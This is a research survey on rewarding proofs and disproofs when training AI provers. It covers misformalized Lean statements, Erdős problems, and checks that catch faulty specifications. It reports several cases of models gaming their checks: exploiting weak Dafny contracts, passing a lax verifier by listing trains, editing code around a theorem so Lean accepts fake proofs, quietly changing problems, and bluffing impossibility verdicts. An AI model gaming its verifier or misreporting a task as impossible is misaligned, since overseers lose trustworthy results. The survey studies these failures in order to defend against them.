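| *c* | How much more "correct" earns than "buggy" on a correct program |
| *s′* | How strongly an update on correct programs changes verdicts on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs |

Indecision is measured as the sum of *h*(1 − *h*) over the programs, where *h* is the model's chance of answering "buggy". A program that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. As the model's verdicts on the correct programs become consistent, *W*ₒ shrinks and κ falls toward zero, so only the comparison of *pr* with *b* remains.

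The condition explains why some runs got worse before they got better. At *pr*/*b* = 1.25, one of the two code models had stopped reporting any bugs by step 30, but by step 100 it was reporting 39% of the buggy programs and still improving.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. This is good evidence for the rule, but the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and every code result comes from a single run.

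### The checker and the lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether checking matters by comparing the certificate checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of *r* at random, regardless of the certificate, with probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery, writing better certificates did not increase the model's expected reward.

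| Datalog task | *pr*/*b* | Honest at the end, checker | Honest at the end, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs | 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Two-level proofs | 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | At most 1% (four runs) |
| Two-level proofs | 0.93 | 35%, 76% | 0% |
| Three-level proofs | 0.92 | 20% to 47% (three runs) | At most 0.2% (three runs) |

Below the threshold, bluffs earn more reward than attempts at first, so the model makes fewer and fewer attempts. Under the checker, the remaining attempts also improve. In the runs at 0.95, their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough for attempts to earn more than bluffs before the model stopped making attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the improvement in attempts and the decline in their number. At 0.80, attempts disappeared too quickly, and every run collapsed under either reward.

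The race suggests starting with a large reward for disproofs and reducing it once the model has improved. On the three-level task, a model first trained on valid certificates alone stayed at least 67% honest at a reward where the untrained model fell to between 4% and 15%.

The kernel checks each disproof, so an agent rewarded only for valid disproofs should get better at finding them, including disproofs of faulty statements.

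### Paying too much for the negative verdict

A larger *r* can also hurt, because rewarding the model for answering "buggy" on buggy programs makes it more likely to give that answer on correct ones. The simple comparison leaves out this effect. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements taken before training to predict that it would become a problem on code when *pr*/*b* exceeded about 2.2. They then trained each model at a ratio of 2 and at a ratio of 3.

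| Model and ratio | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen coder, ratio 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen coder, ratio 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi, ratio 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi, ratio 3 | 87% | 52% |

**At a ratio of 3, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.** They did this even though a correct program has no counterexample, so with a sound checker, calling one buggy never earned a reward. If the models called all the other correct programs buggy, only about 63% of their "buggy" verdicts were right on this evenly split test set.

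Too large a reward for disproofs could also lead the agent to claim often that possible tasks are impossible, even if every formal statement were faithful. The kernel would reject its attempted disproofs, so a developer who required a valid certificate would mainly lose some solutions that the agent could have found. The agent's verdict would mislead anyone who read it without checking the certificate.

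The experiment doesn't show how a model learns from faulty statements, because Bottman and Oblomkov's checker always used the right reference. It compared each Python function with a correct solution and checked each Datalog list against the actual rules, so every certificate it accepted supported a true verdict. Imitating misformalization would require giving the checker the wrong reference for some of the correct programs, so that answering "buggy" would sometimes earn *r* on them.

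The paper's formulas suggest that wrong references would make the problem worse. At a ratio of 3, the Qwen model received a reward of 0.3 for "correct" and 1.225 for a valid counterexample. If it could find an accepted counterexample 90% of the time when the reference was wrong, "buggy" would earn an average of about 1.1 on those programs. Training on correct programs would then reinforce "correct" less strongly, and the damage would begin at a lower counterexample reward. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment had no wrong references.

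An advantage of Lean tasks over the Python task is that an agent can certify either verdict. A developer can therefore reward proofs and disproofs but not unsupported claims. Bottman and Oblomkov used such a reward to prepare some of their Datalog models, and the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. But every Datalog problem has a certificate for one verdict or the other, whereas an agent working in Lean often finds neither a proof nor a disproof.

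If the developer also gives a reward *b* for admitting that a task is unsettled, the agent again has to compare *pr* with *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and the agent can refute only 5% of impossible tasks, the reward for a disproof must exceed 2 to make an attempt worthwhile. At *r* = 2, the cutoff for looking for translation errors doubles to about 6% if 3.3% of the statements are false. A reward large enough to encourage difficult disproofs therefore also encourages the agent to look for easy ones.

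Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on a Datalog model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. When they applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, it still scored derivable goals higher in 92% to 99% of pairs, so the activations still encoded the distinction even though the models' outputs no longer reflected it. A similar test might help separate innocent from deliberate disproofs by showing whether an agent that refutes a faulty Lean statement still represents the English task as possible.

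### Models that meet a faulty specification

Models learn to exploit faulty formal specifications when training rewards it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task had an English description and a formal contract, which states what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output. A program that met the contract earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled without meeting it earned 0.1. Programs that altered the contract or switched off verification earned nothing.

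The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The average includes partial rewards, so it implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs met their contracts at the peak. Tan then examined the five held-out tasks whose outputs the training run had logged. The verifier was right that the programs met their contracts, but the model hadn't done the tasks. Some contracts demanded so little that a trivial program satisfied them. Others included a definition that already computed the answer, so the model only had to call it.

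Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a wider set of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. On these tasks the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to only 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Either fewer shortcuts or the removal of easy tasks would explain the lower scores.

The contracts in Tan's study were too weak, so the model earned undeserved rewards for success. With a reward for disproofs, the model can also earn undeserved rewards from contracts that are too strong. For instance, if the translator omits a restriction on the input, it may be easy to prove that no program can meet the contract.

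*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about cause and effect. Its tasks describe some trains and ask for a general rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound. A lax verifier checks only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter verifier also renames the trains, so that such a list fails but a correct general rule still passes.

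The experiment compared two copies of the same model, trained identically except for the verifier. Midway through training, the copy with the lax verifier began earning more reward than the strict verifier would have given it, and the gap kept growing. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. So the weakness in the check caused the shortcut, at least for this model.

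Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and found 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. This fits the payoff argument that looking for a flaw becomes worthwhile when the honest solution is hard to find. But listing trains is much simpler than spotting a mistranslation in Lean, so the numbers may not carry over.

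### Agents that write or change the statement

An agent that writes its own specification can directly make its task easier by requiring less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write Dafny contracts for existing programs. A contract that requires nothing is always correct, so they also measured how many wrong outputs each contract ruled out. For example, a contract for a program that finds the largest number in a list might require only that the output be at least as large as every element. This would allow 100 as the answer for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

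| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The program provably meets the contract | 0.30 |
| The contract rules out wrong outputs | 0.50 × share ruled out |

Without further safeguards, an empty contract would earn 0.50 from the first three stages, while a meaningful contract that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to empty contracts, including those whose assumptions nothing can satisfy. They also give zero to answers that change the program or assume what they should prove. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't train a model without these safeguards, so the effect of the safeguards is unknown.

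They did test the other parts of the reward on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for ruling out wrong outputs, the contracts became weaker, and the average share of wrong outputs they ruled out fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Dropping the verification stage instead raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning. Some of the contracts that failed were probably too strong for the program, though a proof can also fail because the model left out a supporting step.

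An agent rewarded for proving a task impossible would benefit from a contract that is too strong. SpecRL's verification stage guards against such contracts by requiring the contract to allow what an existing, working program does. This check isn't available when a task is impossible, because no working program exists, or when it is unsolved, because nobody has one yet.

Agents also change problems that someone else has stated. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and reports that models sometimes changed the problem slightly before proving it, by adding assumptions, weakening the conclusion or covering only a special case. An and colleagues consider this a form of reward hacking, but they observed it in prompted agents, not in a training experiment, and they don't report how often it happened. An agent seeking a disproof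 would gain from the opposite changes, such as dropping an assumption or strengthening the conclusion.

Keeping the theorem's text unchanged isn't always enough to prevent this. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper from the LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes such a failure in a Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs suddenly jumped around step 80. The reward program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model had learned to get fake proofs accepted by editing the code around the theorem.

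The team wrote a stricter check that parses the whole file and resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They then compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that passed | Exploiting model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean alone | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Lean and the unchanged theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The stricter check as well | 27.9% | 48.7% |

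The exploiting model looked far better under the old checks but had fewer valid proofs. About 71% of its apparent successes failed the stricter check. The repair helped quickly, but after sixteen further training steps, 203 of the retrained model's 702 proofs that passed the old checks still failed the stricter one.

Provers can also exploit faults in Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that an older version of Lean accepted invalid proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B because it sometimes failed to flag unfinished steps. Developers can fix such faults and forbid edits around the theorem, as the LongCat team did, but an agent can still submit a valid disproof of a mistranslated task.

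## Disproofs as a way to find faulty statements

When a task has been mistranslated, the witness in its disproof usually shows the maintainer of the formal statement where the translation went wrong. The maintainer can substitute the witness into the English problem. If the English claim also fails, the disproof has refuted the intended problem. If the English claim holds, the Lean and English statements differ for that object, and the maintainer only has to find out why.

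*Formal Conjectures* gives an example of a definition that someone could repair this way. The contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + *x*.

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)              -- before
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)    -- after
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the first definition. A prover asked to show that 1 + *x* satisfies it could refute the claim with *i* = 2, since the coefficient of *x*² is zero. This counterexample shows that the definition is missing a limit on *i*.

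### How the repository uses provers

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement in the Formal Conjectures repository. AlphaProof also runs on submissions before the maintainers accept them. After that, AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole collection. People inspect the results, then either record a solution or revise the statement.

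These inspections mostly reveal misformalizations, probably in part because most of the statements have known answers. The collection includes 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 supporting statements, together 78% of the total, and a disproof of any of these almost certainly exposes a mistake. Most of the supporting statements are short tests of definitions, included to catch such mistakes. If a new definition fails a simple test, contributors can fix it before anyone spends money on the conjecture that uses it.

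Bloom regularly clarifies the wording on his Erdős Problems website after these reports, which fits his original plan for the site. Quanta Magazine quotes a blog post in which he hoped that modern mathematics could clear up many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

AlphaProof Nexus, the agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built, uses disproofs in a similar way on a smaller scale. It breaks a proof into lemmas and can send them to AlphaProof. If AlphaProof disproves a lemma, the disproof goes into the agent's prompt so that the agent can correct the lemma. Refuting one of its own lemmas doesn't count as solving the problem, so the agent gains nothing by writing false ones.

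### Problem 978 and a missing condition

Erdős Problem 978 concerns polynomial values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. The polynomial *f* has degree *k* and integer coefficients, and it doesn't factor. Attempts to formalize the problem added three hypotheses to the informal version: *k* is greater than 3, *k* is not a power of two, and no prime's (*k* − 2)th power divides every value of *f*.

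It is easy to overlook the need for the last one. Consider this polynomial of degree 5:

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) + 16*n* + 40.

Any five consecutive whole numbers include at least two even ones, and at least one of these is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. The terms 16*n* and 40 are also multiples of 8, so every value of *f* is divisible by 2³ and none is free of cubes. The polynomial also doesn't factor, by a standard test called Eisenstein's criterion with the prime 5. It therefore refutes the original wording.

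The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, a page of the repository's documentation, also has the wrong exponent in the new condition, *k* − 1 instead of the revised question's *k* − 2. For degree 5, the Lean condition excludes only polynomials whose values are all divisible by the fourth power of a single prime. The polynomial above passes because *f*(0) is 40, which no prime's fourth power divides. It also meets the other hypotheses, so it refutes this version of the statement, even though contributors had already added hypotheses to exclude such cases. Someone may have copied the condition from a related theorem on the same page, about (*k* − 1)-power-free values, where *k* − 1 is correct.

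The page also states a published theorem, which covers every degree from 9 upward, with the same wrong exponent. The product of nine consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 2⁷, so a similar polynomial of degree 9 refutes the Lean version. The page cites a proof of the theorem, so nobody would think this disproof was a discovery. The open question has the same error but no known proof, so a disproof of its Lean version could be mistaken for a discovery.

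### Problem 124 and an unused hypothesis

Errors in the other direction can be harmless. Problem 124 starts with several different bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals must give at least 1. Here the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most one term for each base, where each term has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base. For example, 38 = 9 + 21 + 8, and these terms are 100 in base 3, 111 in base 4 and 11 in base 7.

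In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to prove the repository's Lean version. That version was too weak because it included an unintended hypothesis. But Aristotle's proof never used that hypothesis, so the same argument works without it.

A similar check applies when the formal statement lacks a hypothesis. If the witness satisfies the missing hypothesis, it also refutes the intended claim. For example, suppose the translator drops "odd" from the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. The witness 9 refutes both versions, while 4 refutes only the faulty one.

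It was also unclear which problem Aristotle had solved. In the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with Erdős's problems to confirm the Lean statement "before everyone goes crazy," and to check that the literature didn't already contain a solution. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

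Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists two theorems. In the solved one, the terms can use any power of a base, including 1, while in the other they can use only powers above a chosen starting point.

In the same discussion, Joseph Myers wrote that a problem's literal statement can be much easier to prove or disprove than the intended one, and that this is one of several ways in which the distinction between "solved" and "unsolved" can be unclear. He suggested running an AI system on the whole repository and reporting its successes, its failures and the misformalized statements it exposed. This seems better than a single score, which would count a refuted misformalization as either a success or a failure.

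### What the provers miss

Provers find only some of the faults. AlphaProof disproved none of the 14 unfaithful statements in the audited set of 100. The maintainers found those errors through fixes already made in the repository and further checks by people and language models.

| Fault | Statements | Could a prover expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change in meaning, at least as hard | 7 | Probably not |
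| Unprovable | 4 | Yes, with a disproof |
| Too weak | 3 | Perhaps, with a suspiciously easy proof |

The maintainers think at most two of the three weak statements have a trivial shortcut, so even a perfect prover would have drawn attention to only about six of the 14.

The audited set is frozen once released, so corrections go only into the next version of the benchmark, which keeps the same 100 problems but can change their wording. Otherwise, a higher score on a later test might only mean that a change in wording had made a problem easier or possible to solve. Each release also pins the versions of Lean and Mathlib, because an update can change what a statement means or add a theorem that makes it easier to prove. *Formal Conjectures* therefore asks researchers to report the name of the set and the release they used.

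This policy makes sense for comparing models but not for training them. The four unprovable statements limit every proof-based score on the first release to 96%, which hardly matters when the best system in the paper's tests proved 68%. But a developer who rewarded disproofs on the same release could reward false impossibility verdicts on those four statements in every run. Training scores don't need to stay comparable over time, so the developer should use the latest corrections and leave out statements with known faults.

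### When a disproof is a discovery

Disproving the formal statement of an open problem can either reveal an error in the formalization or give a new theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős with this in mind. A model solves one of its 68 conjectures by proving either the Lean statement or its negation, so a task can be solved even if its conjecture is false. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom translated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom compared each of these with the original problem.

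Problem 74 gives an example of a real disproof. A graph is bipartite if two colors are enough to color its vertices so that the ends of every edge differ. Let *f*(*n*) be a function that grows to infinity, perhaps very slowly. The conjecture was that for every such function, some graph needs infinitely many colors even though deleting *f*(*n*) or fewer edges is enough to turn any of its *n*-vertex subgraphs into a bipartite graph. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that this was true. GPT-6 Astra proved that if *f* grows slowly enough, every graph with this edge-deletion property needs at most three colors.

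The witness here is a function, and the disproof must then rule out every possible graph, which is very different from noticing that a formula fails at zero. Bloom also studied the argument and wrote an informal explanation, which mathematicians can use to compare the result with the original question.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem didn't fit the prove-or-disprove format because the repository's statement asks for a value, which leaves nothing to negate. The problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, assuming the usual axioms determine it. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the statement with three conjectures: the number is 5, the number is 6, and the number is 7.

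At least two of these three conjectures are false. Disproving any one would be an advance, but it would eliminate only one answer. For example, a disproof of 6 would leave both 5 and 7 possible. The statements are also far from independent, since a proof that the number is 6 would refute the other two.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The clearest example from 2026 of a correct impossibility verdict concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that use polynomials to turn *n* numbers into *n* numbers. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map changes volumes near a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

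In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post, which gives a map from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three values:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

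The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this collision with a few minutes of arithmetic.

The counterexample is in dimension three, and it extends to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. It doesn't settle dimension two. Proving the Jacobian conjecture in every dimension is therefore an impossible task, but proving it in dimension two may still be possible.

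Two facts besides the kernel check make this verdict trustworthy. The repository's Lean statement was older than the counterexample. Several independent mathematicians had also checked the map against the conjecture in its usual form, so the verdict didn't depend on the Lean statement alone.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also relied on a statement from the repository. OpenAI's Lean version differs from the repository's only in notation and other technical details. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth flow breaks down. These two allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while the other two concern fluids without one, so the result solves the prize problem as written but doesn't refute the other two.

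### Inspection before credit

Writing the statement in advance prevents an agent from choosing a convenient translation, but it doesn't make the statement faithful. For example, the repository's versions of Problems 124 and 978 existed before anyone tried to solve them. Someone still has to check the statement after a prover settles it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős statements. It settled nine, and after each success experts on the team checked whether the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Problem 125 shows why this check was worthwhile. The question was whether the sums a + b have positive density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4.

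The agent first disproved the claim for ordinary density. This reading is too strong because it requires the sums' share of all whole numbers to approach a limit, and the share could stay above 10% forever without doing so. After the wording changed to "lower density," which only requires the share to stay above some positive level in the long run, the agent disproved that claim too. The second disproof covers both readings, since a set with positive ordinary density also has positive lower density.

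Even after this checking, people can disagree about which problems count as resolved. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of these unambiguously resolved. One of the four is Problem 26, where the agent refuted a weaker variant, which refutes the original claim too. Problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density." Problem 12 remains open because the agent settled only two of its three parts, and Problem 138 remains open because the agent settled only a variant.

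Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what they meant. Another problem on Ben Green's list is whether two sets of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green told the team that he had intended complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for the complex case. The team wrote a Lean statement to test whether it refuted the intended conjecture, and the agent proved that it did. Because that statement was new, its credibility depends on Green's clarification and the team's reading of it.

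The evidence is less clear for the 492 OEIS conjectures that Gemini translated. Tsoukalas and colleagues report 44 proofs of conjectures "that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven." Adamczewski takes this to mean that people reviewed all 44 conjectures the agent had resolved and found no misformalizations. But the original sentence could also mean that 44 results remained after reviewers discarded others, in which case the figure wouldn't show how often a resolved statement was faulty.

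Even on Adamczewski's reading, 44 is a small sample. If 6.6% of resolved conjectures were misformalized, a random sample of 44 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. His benchmark, OEIS Open, reused all 492 statements without further validation, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a limit of $50 per statement. At an error rate of 6.6%, about ten of those results would be for the wrong problem.

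The rate may be lower here because these conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so their meaning doesn't depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions. But truncated subtraction and division cause trouble in such statements, and Adamczewski thinks at least some of the conjectures are probably misformalized. When he rechecked the Opus results with Comparator, it rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had what he calls an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check, so the total became 144.

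Adamczewski argues that the benchmark is still useful for comparing models, because misformalizations are unlikely to favor one model strongly over another. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it doesn't justify treating each disproof as a result about the original conjecture. That would require comparing the Lean statement with the OEIS entry. Only the resolved conjectures need this check, and they make up fewer than a third of the 492 statements.

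## Checks and reward rules that limit false impossibility verdicts

People can compare 147 resolved OEIS conjectures with their sources by hand, but not the thousands of disproofs that an agent may submit during training. Developers can automate part of that comparison with checks that run before the agent sees the task and others that run on the finished disproof, though each check misses some faults.

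### Fixing and testing the statement

The developer should finalize the formal statement and its exact negation before the agent starts. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system in which a host program controls all the text before and after the proof. The agent supplies only the tactics, which the host inserts. The prompts in *LLM2Cert* (2026) likewise include locked definitions and a locked theorem, and forbid the model from changing what it has to prove.

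Locking stops an agent from shopping for a false translation, but any error in the locked statement remains.

It helps to store the English problem, and any conventions its author took for granted, with the Lean statement. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. The project gives its model judge a file of constraints that appear earlier in the source, because a formula copied on its own often loses them.

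Test lemmas check the definitions that a statement uses. *Formal Conjectures* reports 2,144 test statements and 608 general lemmas about new definitions, and the repository contains proofs of about 98% of them.

A test can help find errors like one that contributors corrected in the Lean version of an Erdős problem. The problem is whether one can divide a group into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes, with every element in exactly one coset. The Lean version used a general definition of partition that, for subgroups, requires the parts to generate the group but not to cover it.

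In the whole numbers modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and together generate the group, so they met the definition, although neither contains 1 or 5. An agent could have used them to refute the claim that no such division exists. The test lemma "every element is in some part" would have exposed the mistake, because these subgroups are a counterexample to that lemma.

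Tests miss cases that nobody thought of, and testing a definition doesn't check the hypotheses of the theorem that uses it. Programming tasks allow broader tests. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took problems from the practice site LeetCode and finalized the test cases before a model wrote any specification. Some cases pair an input with the right output, and others contain a wrong output or an invalid input.

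A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct output or accepts an invalid input for which no output could be correct. Either error could let an agent prove that no program meets the specification. Accepting an incorrect output makes the specification too weak, which can only lead to undeserved rewards for success.

### Vacuity and numerical checks

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check runs on a finished proof. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, an opaque proposition that Lean has no information about, and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

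```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

example : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ 7 < n → VacQ := by
  intro n h
  exfalso
  omega
```

This is the earlier vacuous theorem about numbers below 5 and above 7, with `VacQ` in place of "*n* is even". The proof derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, so it works for any conclusion. The check can miss a vacuous theorem if the proof starts by rearranging the conclusion. For instance, a proof that starts by splitting the conclusion into two parts fails on `VacQ`, which has no parts to split.

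The formula that led to this check, DLMF 7.13.5, approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral *C*(*z*), a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of strictly increasing real part.

No such list exists. If *x* + *iy* is a zero, so is its mirror image *y* + *ix*. Zeros far from the origin come close to the real axis, so their mirror images have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, and no zero can come first in the list. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory and the theorem was vacuous. Lean still accepted the proof. In Mei and Douglas's comparison, only the vacuity check flagged the theorem, while the model judges and every other method rated the translation faithful.

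Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" is the obvious repair, but it would make things worse for a developer who rewards disproofs. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list of all the zeros still can't exist. If the translator then allows ties, the list exists, but half of its entries have real parts that shrink toward 0, when under the formula they should grow without limit. This makes the statement false, so an agent could refute it. A correct version has to leave out the mirror images.

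Vacuity checks guard against undeserved rewards for proofs. They don't help with false disproofs, because nobody can prove the exact negation of a vacuous statement. The checks also need a finished proof to test. Mei and Douglas deliberately gave 20 statements impossible hypotheses, and the vacuity check flagged none, apparently because the statements had no finished proofs. A model that compared an English back-translation of each statement with its source flagged all 20.

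Mei and Douglas's numerical check targets false disproofs. A program converts the Lean statement into Python, samples points from its domain and compares the two sides of the formula. If the sides differ at a point, that point is a counterexample, and the developer can find it before an agent does.

On the translations that Zhang and colleagues released, this check flagged 41 statements that the dataset labeled correct, and expert review found a real defect in all 41. One concerns a function *f* that is analytic on a neighborhood of the unit disk, with *f*(0) ≠ 0. Let *T*ₘ(*z*) be the Taylor polynomial of *f*(*z*)/*f*(0) up to degree *m*. The text claims that some constant *C* satisfies

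|1 − *T*ₘ(*z*)| ≤ *C*|*z*|^(*m* + 1)

for every *m* and every *z* in the disk. If *f*(*z*) = *e*^*z* and *m* = 1, the left side is |*z*| and the right side is *C*|*z*|², which is smaller when *z* is close enough to 0. The Lean version matched the text, so no comparison of the two could have found the fault. The claim becomes true if *f*(*z*)/*f*(0) replaces the 1, so the text may contain a misprint.

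Random sampling is bad at catching formulas that fail only at isolated points. It will almost never pick *x* = 0 when testing *x* / *x* = 1, so a developer should add 0, 1 and the ends of each range to the test values by hand.

Mei and Douglas combined the numerical and vacuity checks with model judges and rejected a statement if any check flagged it. The table compares this method with using GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

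| | DLMF statements | Zhang and colleagues' translations | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect among accepted, combined checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Incorrect among accepted, GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Correct but flagged, combined checks | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |
| Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |

The combined checks let through fewer errors but rejected many more statements labeled correct. The DLMF comparison also favors them because it includes 100 statements from the project's own error log, and the numerical or vacuity check had originally found 76 of those errors. The other two columns are fairer, although some of their labels are wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' data, experts considered only 35 of the flagged statements labeled correct to be false alarms, about 14% of all statements labeled correct.

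The whole procedure cost about $0.31 per statement, two-thirds of it for the numerical check. That is cheap for a benchmark, but checking AlphaProof's 80 million translations would cost about $25 million. A developer with that many statements would have to run the expensive checks only on the statements an agent disproves.

### Comparing independent translations

A developer can also have two systems translate the problem separately and use a prover to show that the results are equivalent. Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof with limited compute to compare machine translations with expert translations of the same problems, then used the matches to train the translator.

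This catches occasional slips, but a proof of equivalence can be worthless when both statements are false, because any two false statements are logically equivalent. For example, "every odd number above 1 is prime" is equivalent to "*x* / *x* = 1 for every real *x*". A strong prover could disprove both and combine the disproofs into a proof of equivalence. It is safer to require a proof that the two versions impose the same hypotheses and the same conclusion on each object.

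Wang and colleagues compare two forms of each specification, one that describes a correct output and one that a computer can run. For each specification, a theorem states that the two forms agree for every valid input. Attempts to prove these theorems exposed faults in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the test cases and the model judges.

Both forms can still contain the same misunderstanding. Expert review found nine such cases in a test set of 300 problems. The gap between agreement and correctness was wider for specifications from Wang and colleagues' trained models. The two forms provably agreed in 99.2% of the accepted outputs, but reviewers confirmed only 90 of 100 sampled outputs as correct. All the errors were in the definition of a valid input, which the theorem assumes. A definition that admits too many inputs is equivalent to a missing hypothesis, a common cause of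 false disproofs.

A simpler rule is to reward an impossibility verdict only if the agent disproves both translations. Suppose 3.3% of tasks that are possible get a false translation. If errors are independent, both translations are false for 0.1% of these tasks. If half of the errors come from tasks that both translators always get wrong, the figure is about 1.7%, so the second translation only halves the error rate.

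### Replaying the witness

A disproof also provides new evidence: the witness. To replay it, someone translates the witness back into the terms of the English problem, then checks that it meets every condition the author intended and that the conclusion fails for it when the symbols have their ordinary meanings. If both are true, the intended claim is false, even if the translation contains other errors.

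A proof may use a different object from the one proposed, as happened in Li and colleagues' experiments. The reward program should therefore require the agent to name its witness and prove a statement that contains it.

A program can sometimes check both points with ordinary arithmetic. Otherwise, a person or a model has to check them. Judging one object should be easier than judging a whole translation, because the reviewer knows where to look.

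*Aristotle* gives four disproofs suitable for practice. They refute exercises from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's analysis textbook, all since corrected.

| Claim in Lean | Witness | What replay shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* has derivative *L* at *x*₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0, the linear approximation's error is less than ε\|*x* − *x*₀\| near *x*₀ | A constant *f*, at *x* = *x*₀ | The error and the bound are both 0 | Use "at most" |
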